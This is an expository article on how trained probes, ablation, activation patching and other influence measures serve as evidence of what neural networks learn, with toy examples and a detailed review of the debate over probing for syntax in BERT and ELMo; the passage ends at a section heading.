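# Trained probes and influence measures as evidence of what a neural network has learned

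## What it means to say that a network has learned something

Probing and influence measurement are two ways of finding out what a neural network has learned. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training objective, which is a score for how wrong the output is. An automatic procedure then changes the weights in small steps to lower that score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, a language model's objective is usually to predict the next word of a text, or a blanked-out word, and it includes nothing about nouns, verbs or sentence structure.

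Many researchers claim to have found learned properties inside trained networks, such as grammar in language models, the physical contacts between amino acids in protein models, and the state of the board in a model that had seen only lists of Othello moves. Some train a small classifier on the network's internal numbers. Some measure how strongly one part of the computation affects another. Others look only at the network's output. These kinds of evidence can disagree, and it is then unclear whether the network learned the property, the classifier did, or the property is present in the network but unused.

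### Activations and layers

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines the numbers using its weights, and passes a new vector to the next layer. The vectors that the network computes internally are called activations. They depend on the input, even after training has fixed the weights.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to that vector. A researcher can stop the computation after, for example, layer 7 and copy the vector at the fourth token. In the smaller version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that vector has 768 entries. Few of them have an obvious meaning on their own, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

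### Probes, influence measures and behavioural tests

A probe is a small model that researchers train, with labels, to predict a property from the activations of a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the arrangement as two models with two datasets. The original model maps an input to an output and has its own training data. The probe maps the original model's activations at some layer to a property, and learns from a separate dataset that pairs each input with the right label. The commonest probe is linear:

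p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W is a matrix with one row per label, and b holds one number per label. W h + b gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b. With 768 activations and 17 parts of speech as the labels, W alone holds 13,056 numbers, so the probe can itself learn some things from its training data. Researchers therefore test it on inputs left out of that data.

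An influence measure involves no training on labels for the property. The researcher changes an input or an activation and records the effect on the network's later states or outputs. The change can be very small. If a stretch of the network turns the numbers x₁ … xₙ into the numbers y₁ … yₘ, its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ / ∂xⱼ

in which each entry gives the rate at which output i changes as input j changes slightly.

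Researchers can also make larger changes. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction from the activations and observe what changes. They have to put some value in its place, and the choice matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes setting a component to zero from setting it to its average over ordinary text, and notes that researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless it is the component's default value. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the one from another input and check whether the output changes accordingly. In Mueller's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The managers", stores one activation, swaps it in while running the model on "The manager", and measures how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

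Influence scores are numbers, so a fixed procedure, the conversion step, has to turn them into the form a claim requires, such as a tree for grammar, a contact map for proteins or a list of words. Belinkov discusses studies that feed scores for pairs of words into a standard parsing algorithm, and counts them as probing without trained parameters, but cautions that the algorithm has its own complexity. This reservation is serious because an algorithm that can return only trees will return a tree even for random scores.

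A behavioural test uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, and its value depends on how well those inputs separate rival explanations. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses a good example by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then prompted it with codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers in 34% of cases. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that every code had the wrong name but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on the rotated scheme, compared with 13% when the names were shuffled at random. A model that had merely memorised pairs from its training text should have done badly on the rotated scheme.

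### Decodable, used, or a product of training

"The model learned X" can mean that X is decodable, that the network uses X, or that X came from training.

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations more accurately than a stated baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Another is the probe's accuracy on a control task, where the labels are arbitrary and the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe that does well on the control task owes its accuracy to its own capacity. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies that accurate probes can also exploit the format of a task.

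A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Suppose that two activations are each 0 or 1 and the property is "exactly one of them is 1". The activations fully determine the property, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

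A network uses a property if changing the information about it inside the network changes the output in the predicted way. A probe may decode a property accurately even if the network does not use it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a network that solves mazes and other puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes decoded information about the puzzle's constraints, but ablating the directions they relied on had either a weak effect on the final solution or about the same effect as ablating random directions. The measured effect of an ablation also depends on which aspect of the output is measured. Ablating one of the two states throughout a maze run lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points but barely changed the token-by-token accuracy of the answer.

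The layers where a property is decodable can also differ from those where it has effects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe on the full activation vector succeeds at every layer, whereas intervening along one chosen direction has by far its most clearly focused effect at layer 5. A weaker probe, which uses only the position along that direction, is perfect at layer 5 but is also informative at every layer from 0 to 15. It therefore narrows the search without identifying the layer, and it does not show whether an intervention would work.

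To show that a property came from training, researchers need an untrained baseline, which is the same measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes could decode a good deal of information even from random features. This is possible because a network with random weights scrambles its input but need not destroy it, and a probe may be able to undo the scrambling.

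Training can also leave a network with information about a property that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander and two colleagues built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting networks. A difference between the trained and the untrained network is therefore evidence about where the property came from, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

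### What "naturally" can mean

The word "naturally" in claims that a network learned something "naturally" is also ambiguous. It has at least three meanings, each of which requires different evidence.

Saying that a network has learned a property can mean that the property is absent from the untrained network. Some properties are already supplied by the input or the architecture. For example, a standard transformer receives each word's position along with the word, so a probe may find position before any training. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows whether the property was there before training.

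To say that a network learned a property naturally can mean that its original training objective produced the property without labels for it. A network trained on sentences marked "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" does not learn grammaticality naturally in this sense, but a network trained only to fill in missing words might. The labels a researcher later uses to train a probe do not count against the claim, because the network's weights are frozen by then. The evidence for the claim comes from the training data and the objective, and measurements of activations cannot replace it.

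Saying that a network has learned a property can also mean that the property is part of the network's own computation, rather than a structure that the probe or the conversion step built from material the network handles in some other way. Only an intervention provides direct evidence about this.

A property can satisfy either meaning without satisfying the other. Word position does not count as learned when the trained network is compared with an untrained one, though a trained language model may well depend on it. The useless property in Ravichander's experiment arose even though the training objective included no labels for it, and there is no reason to think the network uses it in any computation.

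### Two very small networks

A network with two activations is enough to show how trained probes and influence measures can each mislead. The bits a and b are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The activations are h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and the output is y = 3h₁.

A linear probe for b with weights (0, 10) and constant −5 is right on all four possible inputs. With two labels, the softmax reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the probe's score. When h₂ is 0, the score is −5 and the probe assigns "b = 1" a probability of 0.007. When h₂ is 1, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. However, the Jacobian of the output with respect to (h₁, h₂) is (3, 0) everywhere, so replacing h₂ with zero, its average of ½ or any other value doesn't change y. The network doesn't use b, even though b is perfectly decodable. A probe for a would be just as accurate, so accuracy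 can't show which bit the network uses.

In a modified version of the network, both activations copy the same bit, h₁ = h₂ = a, and the output is "h₁ or h₂", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The formula y = h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂ extends this output to values between 0 and 1, and it agrees with "or" when each activation is 0 or 1.

| Bit a | Intervention | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
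| 1 | none | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | set h₁ to 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | set h₂ to 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | set both to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | patch h₁ from an input with a = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

When a is 1, ablating either copy alone changes nothing, although the output depends only on a. The Jacobian, (1 − h₂, 1 − h₁), is also (0, 0) when a is 1, but it is (1, 1) when a is 0. A researcher who tested only inputs with a = 1, one component at a time, would conclude that neither activation matters.

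Mueller calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Ablation rests on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C, so studies built on that idea systematically miss overdetermined causes. Researchers can find the dependence by removing both copies or by patching in the other direction, but they have to think of trying these. Large networks do contain this sort of redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

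Influence is also not necessarily transitive, meaning that A can influence B and B can influence C without A influencing C. Mueller retells a philosopher's story in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an activation in layer 2 can influence one in layer 5, which influences the output, even though the layer 2 activation makes no difference to the output. Measuring the influence of one internal state on another therefore doesn't establish that the first affects the output, which requires a separate measurement.

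Behavioural tests have a different weakness, which is that they cannot distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. The "or" network gives the same output on every input as a network with a single copy of the bit, and the network y = 3h₁ behaves the same whether or not h₂ exists. Yetman makes the general point with look-up tables, which store each input next to its answer. A table could reproduce any finite function that a network computes by processing information about the input. Tests on unfamiliar inputs make it implausible that a network is using a table, but they don't show which internal states produce its outputs.

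### Is information enough for representation?

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state of an animal or machine represent something. Machine learning researchers call any activation vector a "representation" of its input. Philosophers mean more by the word, because saying that a system represents a property offers an explanation of what the system does.

If carrying information were enough to make something a representation, there would be far too many representations. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the kind of ink the printer had in stock. A traveller finding the way uses only the information about the streets.

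Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation and makes each testable by experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. The mutual information between property and activations is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's average loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees high mutual information. In the network y = 3h₁, the uncertainty about b is 1 bit and the probe's loss is about 0.01 bits, so the activations must carry at least about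 0.99 bits of information about b.

The standard for showing use is more demanding. Harding requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions. A probe is plausible if it could represent how the rest of the network might read the property. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, that is evidence of use. If the result is 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has disturbed something else.

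Requiring every probe to become uncertain resolves the problem with the "or" network. Ablating h₁ leaves a probe that reads h₂ as certain as before, so the researcher has not yet removed the information, and the unchanged output doesn't show whether the network uses it. Setting both activations to ½ does make all such probes uncertain, and for a = 1 the output drops from 1 to 0.75. Nobody can check every probe in a real network, and Harding treats the definition as an ideal that experiments approach by training several. Even then, back-up mechanisms in later layers may hide the effect, or the intervention may push the activations so far from their usual values that the output changes for reasons unrelated to the property. Both problems have less room to arise when there are fewer layers between the intervention and the output.

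The criterion of possible error is meant to explain failures. Harding supposes that BERT rates the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the mistake by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the explanation is right, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and changing nothing else, should make the model rate the sentence as more grammatical.

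Yetman keeps the requirements of information and use in a slightly different form and drops the requirement of possible error. A traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto should help to explain any journey across the city. The map examples show that error is only one source of failure, but they are a weaker argument against the requirement of possible error, which is met whenever a state could be wrong, as both maps could.

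There is little disagreement that a representation must be used. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose work both authors draw on, likewise holds that representations stand in relations to the world that a system can exploit, and that they take part in internal processes that serve a task. On any of these accounts, a probe alone cannot establish that a network represents a property. Hu and colleagues use different terms. They call information "represented" when it is decodable and "computationally implicated" when later computation draws on it. They would therefore describe bit b as represented, which Harding would deny. The terms "decodable" and "used" mark the same distinction without depending on a particular account of representation.

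### The same difficulty in the study of brains

Probing came to machine learning from neuroscience, where it is called decoding. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace it to studies of the early 2000s in which researchers trained classifiers on brain activity to predict what a person was seeing. Neuroscientists soon met a problem they call "decoding from the retina". A stage of processing cannot add information about the outside world that its input lacked, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract from the retina whatever can be extracted from a late visual area. Nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises faces. Similarly, whatever a probe can extract from one layer of a network, a sufficiently powerful probe could extract from an earlier layer or from the raw pixels or words that go into the network.

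Many neuroscientists responded by allowing only linear decoders, because a downstream brain region could plausibly read out a linear combination of its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation but warn that most steps between layers in language networks are not linear, so a linear probe is an imperfect model of what the next layer can extract. They also recommend the reverse procedure, encoding, which predicts the activations from the property and measures how much of their variation the property explains. Encoding shows how prominent a property is among everything else in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. For example, in the network y = 3h₁, the idle bit b accounts for half of the variance in the activations and none of the variance in the output.

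Experiments on brains have shown both of the failures seen in the small networks. Hu and colleagues describe work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a motor area in mice preparing a movement. When they silenced the area in one hemisphere, the preparatory activity was displaced but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could restore the other, much as either copy of the bit can sustain the "or".

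Even a large effect can mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region stops the song at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden intervention also disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song overstates what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues conclude that showing that a component matters does not show what it does. Anyone who claims that a component performs some operation should be able to predict which later quantities an intervention will change, in what direction, and which will stay the same. They add that every such result depends partly on how it was measured, and that a proposed mechanism should still be found when the random seed or the model changes. These principles put the questions in order but do not set how large an effect has to be, a threshold that Harding leaves to the purposes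 of the investigator.

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every activation, rerun the same input with a single number changed, and build an untrained copy of the network for comparison. A neuroscientist cannot do any of this with a brain.

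## Grammar in BERT as read by trained probes

BERT became the standard test case for probes soon after Google released it in 2018. Its developers trained it to fill in words blanked out of a large body of English text, using the text on both sides of each gap, and to tell whether one passage had followed another in the original. Neither task involves parse trees, parts of speech or any other grammatical label, so if BERT contains grammar, the training objective didn't supply it.

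There is some reason to expect BERT to learn grammar. In "The chef who ran to the stores ___ out of food", the missing word is "was", because the verb agrees with "chef", not the nearer "stores". Information about which words belong together grammatically helps to fill gaps like this one. But word associations are enough to fill many others, so good predictions alone don't show that BERT has learned grammar.

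Between 2019 and 2021, researchers argued about whether probes had found grammar in models like BERT or had learned it themselves. Several of the experiments used ELMo, a slightly older language model whose recurrent layers process words one at a time in each direction, so their numbers may not apply to BERT.

### The structural probe

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" depends on "was" and "ran" depends on "chef". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanied the original paper, Hewitt gives the distance from "chef" to "was" as 1 and from "store" to "was" as 4, even though "store" is right next to "was". Any two words at distance 1 are linked, so the distances determine the whole tree except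 for the direction of the links.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether these distances can be read off the activations. The vectors have to carry much besides grammar, so the raw distances between them need not match the tree. The probe therefore consists of a matrix B that transforms the vectors first:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

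The researchers ran the frozen network on a sentence and copied each word's vector from one layer, taking the average where BERT had split a word into pieces. For each pair of words, they subtracted one vector from the other, multiplied the result by B, and added up the squares of the entries. They trained a single B for all sentences, adjusting it to bring these sums as close as possible to the tree distances in a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand.

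Squaring the distance has a geometric justification. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. "Store" is then four perpendicular steps from "was", so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't always match the number of links. If three words all depended on a fourth, for example, each would have to lie directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible. Hewitt and Manning chose the square simply because it worked better in practice.

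A conversion step then turns the predicted distances into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word not yet connected. A tree built from random distances would score badly, because it would include each correct link with probability 2/n in a sentence of n words, or 10% for 20 words.

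Hewitt and Manning measured the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 when the two orderings match.

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
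| The same vectors, passed through a random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

They trained a second probe so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² matched a word's depth, meaning its number of links from the top of the tree. Depth supplies the missing direction of each link, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent one. At layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe found the top word in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the random recurrent layer. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but the probes' accuracy stopped improving once B's output had 64 or 128.

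Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". "Entire" somewhat overstates the result, since with 82.5% of links correct, about three of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence are wrong. Hewitt's article shows some of the mistakes, such as linking "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do. But in the same examples, the subject stayed close to its verb even with several plural nouns in between.

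### Control tasks and selectivity

A full-sized B for BERT-large has more than a million adjustable numbers, and the training sentences come with correct trees. The probe might therefore learn English grammar from the trees and use BERT's vectors only as a record of which words the sentence contains. Hewitt and Manning replied that the probe barely beats the simple chain, if at all, when given word vectors without context or averages of them. This only partly answers the objection, because context-free vectors don't contain word order, so no probe could parse from them. The random recurrent layer is a fairer comparison, and the probe beat the chain by 11 points there, although the layer had not been trained to process context.

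Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag, in roughly the proportions of the 45 real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. For dependency links, they arbitrarily assigned each distinct word to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

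A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The results below are for ELMo's first layer, and each hidden layer in a multilayer probe has 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
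|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency links, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags. Most of the extra capacity therefore didn't help with grammar, and cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the usual way to constrain probes, did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective. On dependency links, by contrast, multilayer probes were clearly more accurate, so some information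 about the tree may be present in a form that a bilinear probe can't extract.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on a random recurrent layer, which makes the second layer look little better than random. The probe's selectivity on the same layers was 26.0, 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must rely on something else.

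However, a control task detects only one kind of learning by the probe. A probe could learn from its training labels that a word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective. This rule doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe would still count as selective. Hewitt and Liang also didn't test the structural probe or BERT. Their results make it reasonable to distrust large probes, but they don't provide a corrected score for the trees in BERT.

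### The argument from information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the idea that probes should be simple. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a grammatical property and the activations, and most of their argument follows from that definition.

Let T be a word's part of speech, S the sentence and R the activations. The network computes R from S, and by the data-processing inequality no computation can add information about T:

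I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

This is the principle behind "decoding from the retina". Pimentel and colleagues add an assumption, that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different words in context. There are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Each vector then identifies the sentence it came from, and in principle someone could run BERT backwards. Recovering S from R is also a computation, so the inequality holds in the other direction as well:

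I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S)

BERT gives every word in context a different vector, so its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers know this before they train any probe, and it is also true of any untrained network that does the same. Saying that BERT has learned grammar must therefore mean something other than that its activations contain information about grammar, since the plain text contains all of it.

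Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train, because a probe's loss only sets a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the activations encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because learning to predict the tag from the activations is the same as finding the information in them.

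Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to one is a look-up table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, yet much of knowing a language is memorised vocabulary. The two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, presumably because it combined the final -s with signs of a proper noun. They saw this as a risk of unselective probes. Pimentel and colleagues answer that errors are a reason to use a more accurate probe. The two probes are only 0.1 points apart overall, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

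*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another difficulty with control tasks. It tests a method that prompts the language model itself for the labels. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations can't contain the random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But a random tag depends only on the word, and activations do contain the word's identity. A high control score can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

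Pimentel and colleagues trained large probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages to see how much context adds. They compared its activations with fastText, which gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either vector, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the type of dependency link between two words, such as subject or object, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% (in English) and by less than 5% in five languages.

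Some of these gains were negative, which is impossible if BERT's vectors identify the word, as the theory assumes. The probes had too little data to recover all the information. Information can therefore be present in the activations without being usable in practice, just as an encrypted file carries the same information as its plain text for someone with the key but is unreadable without it. The next layer of BERT can also use only the information it can extract, because it is a fixed computation of limited size. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that BERT may make grammar easier to extract. They call for a precise definition of ease but don't offer one.

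### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed such a measure. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, a label to which it gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so a good probe would make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that. The description length is the total number of bits.

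The simpler version is the online code. Alice sends a small first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until the data run out. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 cost 1 bit each. If the probe already gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99, the remaining 900 labels cost 13 bits and the total is 113. If the probe does no better than chance until it has seen 500 labels, the total is about 507. Both probes may finish with the same accuracy, and only the description length shows that one of them needed far more teaching.

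The other version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with both codes, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the results for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
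|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. The variational code gave similar results. It also removes units that a probe doesn't need, so nobody had to choose a small probe by hand. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, while those for random tags kept between 137 and 481. Across ten probe designs tried on the context-free vectors, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real one.

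Voita and Titov also made a partly untrained network by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes for types of dependency link scored 94.0 on the first layer of the trained network and 90.3 on that of the random one. The online code took 74 kilobits with the trained layer, 106 with the random layer and 175 with the word vectors alone. Training made these labels easier to learn, but about two thirds of the reduction in code length relative to the word vectors also appeared with random weights, because a random layer mixes in information about the neighbouring words. In one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained second layer did slightly worse than the random one under the variational code.

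Description length gives "easy to extract" a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on the kind of probe and how it learns. The online code, for instance, is shorter when a particular training procedure can learn the labels from fewer examples. Information that is easy for the probe to extract may not be easy for later layers of the network to use.

### Simple probes and hard tasks

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raised a related objection in *Pareto Probing*. The variational code needs a prior, which sets in advance which weights take few bits to encode, and a researcher can choose the prior to favour a particular result. They propose reporting both accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for a given set of vectors form a curve, and the area under it (the hypervolume) summarises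 how well probes of all sizes do.

They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. For multilayer probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. They compared BERT with fastText, random vectors (one for each distinct word) and one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity.

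Simple probes nearly always did better on the one-hot and random vectors than on BERT. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. It is implausible that a list of arbitrary word codes contains more grammar than BERT does, and the researchers call the result nonsensical. It arises because a word's identity nearly determines its label. Looking up each word's label from the training data gives 86% accuracy on English parts of speech and 68% on types of dependency link. A very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which one-hot vectors encode in the most convenient form.

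The comparison somewhat favored the one-hot vectors, because training adjusted them along with the probe, and the nuclear norm doesn't measure those adjustments. The random vectors stayed fixed. The finding is a difficulty for the view that simpler probes are more trustworthy, since a strong enough preference for simple probes favors vectors that contain no context.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy and moved on to full dependency parsing. Their probe was a simplified parser that couldn't process context itself, so any information about context had to come from the vectors. BERT now led clearly in English, with a hypervolume of 0.57 against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. It also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It fell slightly behind fastText only in Marathi, 0.25 against 0.27, where the training set has only about 3,000 words.

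These results support Hewitt and Manning's decision to test whole trees. They also help explain why the gains in the eleven-language experiment were small, since labelling single words and links requires little information beyond what a dictionary contains.

### Grammatical sentences made of nonsense words

Meaning is another confounding factor in real sentences. Words that often occur together, such as "chef" and "food", tend to be close in the syntax tree, so a probe can predict part of the structure from meaning. Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning with sentences like Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

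Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the idea to probes. They took a set of parsed English sentences, replaced the regular nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words with suitable endings, and named the result after Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The sentence about the chef would become something like "The splick who ran to the troaf was out of drenth", and its correct tree would stay the same. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions, reasoning that a probe should do equally well on each if it extracts only grammar.

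All the probes did worse on the nonsense sentences, both with BERT and with two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One probe used Hewitt and Manning's distance formula but was trained to predict the tree rather than the distances. Its percentage of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. It still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a probe given only fastText vectors and word positions.

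The structural probe started with a smaller lead over its baseline. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the probe by distance correlation, using a baseline that ignores the words and returns a typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2, at 0.580, fell just below the 0.584 scored by a chain that links each word to the next.

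The drop shows that probes trained on ordinary text rely partly on meaning, so their scores overstate how much grammar they read from the activations. It doesn't show that BERT lacks grammar. A matrix B fitted to ordinary sentences is likely to rely on meaning, so it may work poorly on sentences without meaning even if the activations still contain the grammatical structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make this point and draw no conclusion about the models. To settle the question, they would have needed to train probes on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few invented words.

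They also question how much grammar these scores measure. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if one ignores the direction and type of the links, and some of these trees are much more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, there are just over a billion possible trees, so a probe that finds undirected links solves only a small part of syntax.

### What a probe result can establish

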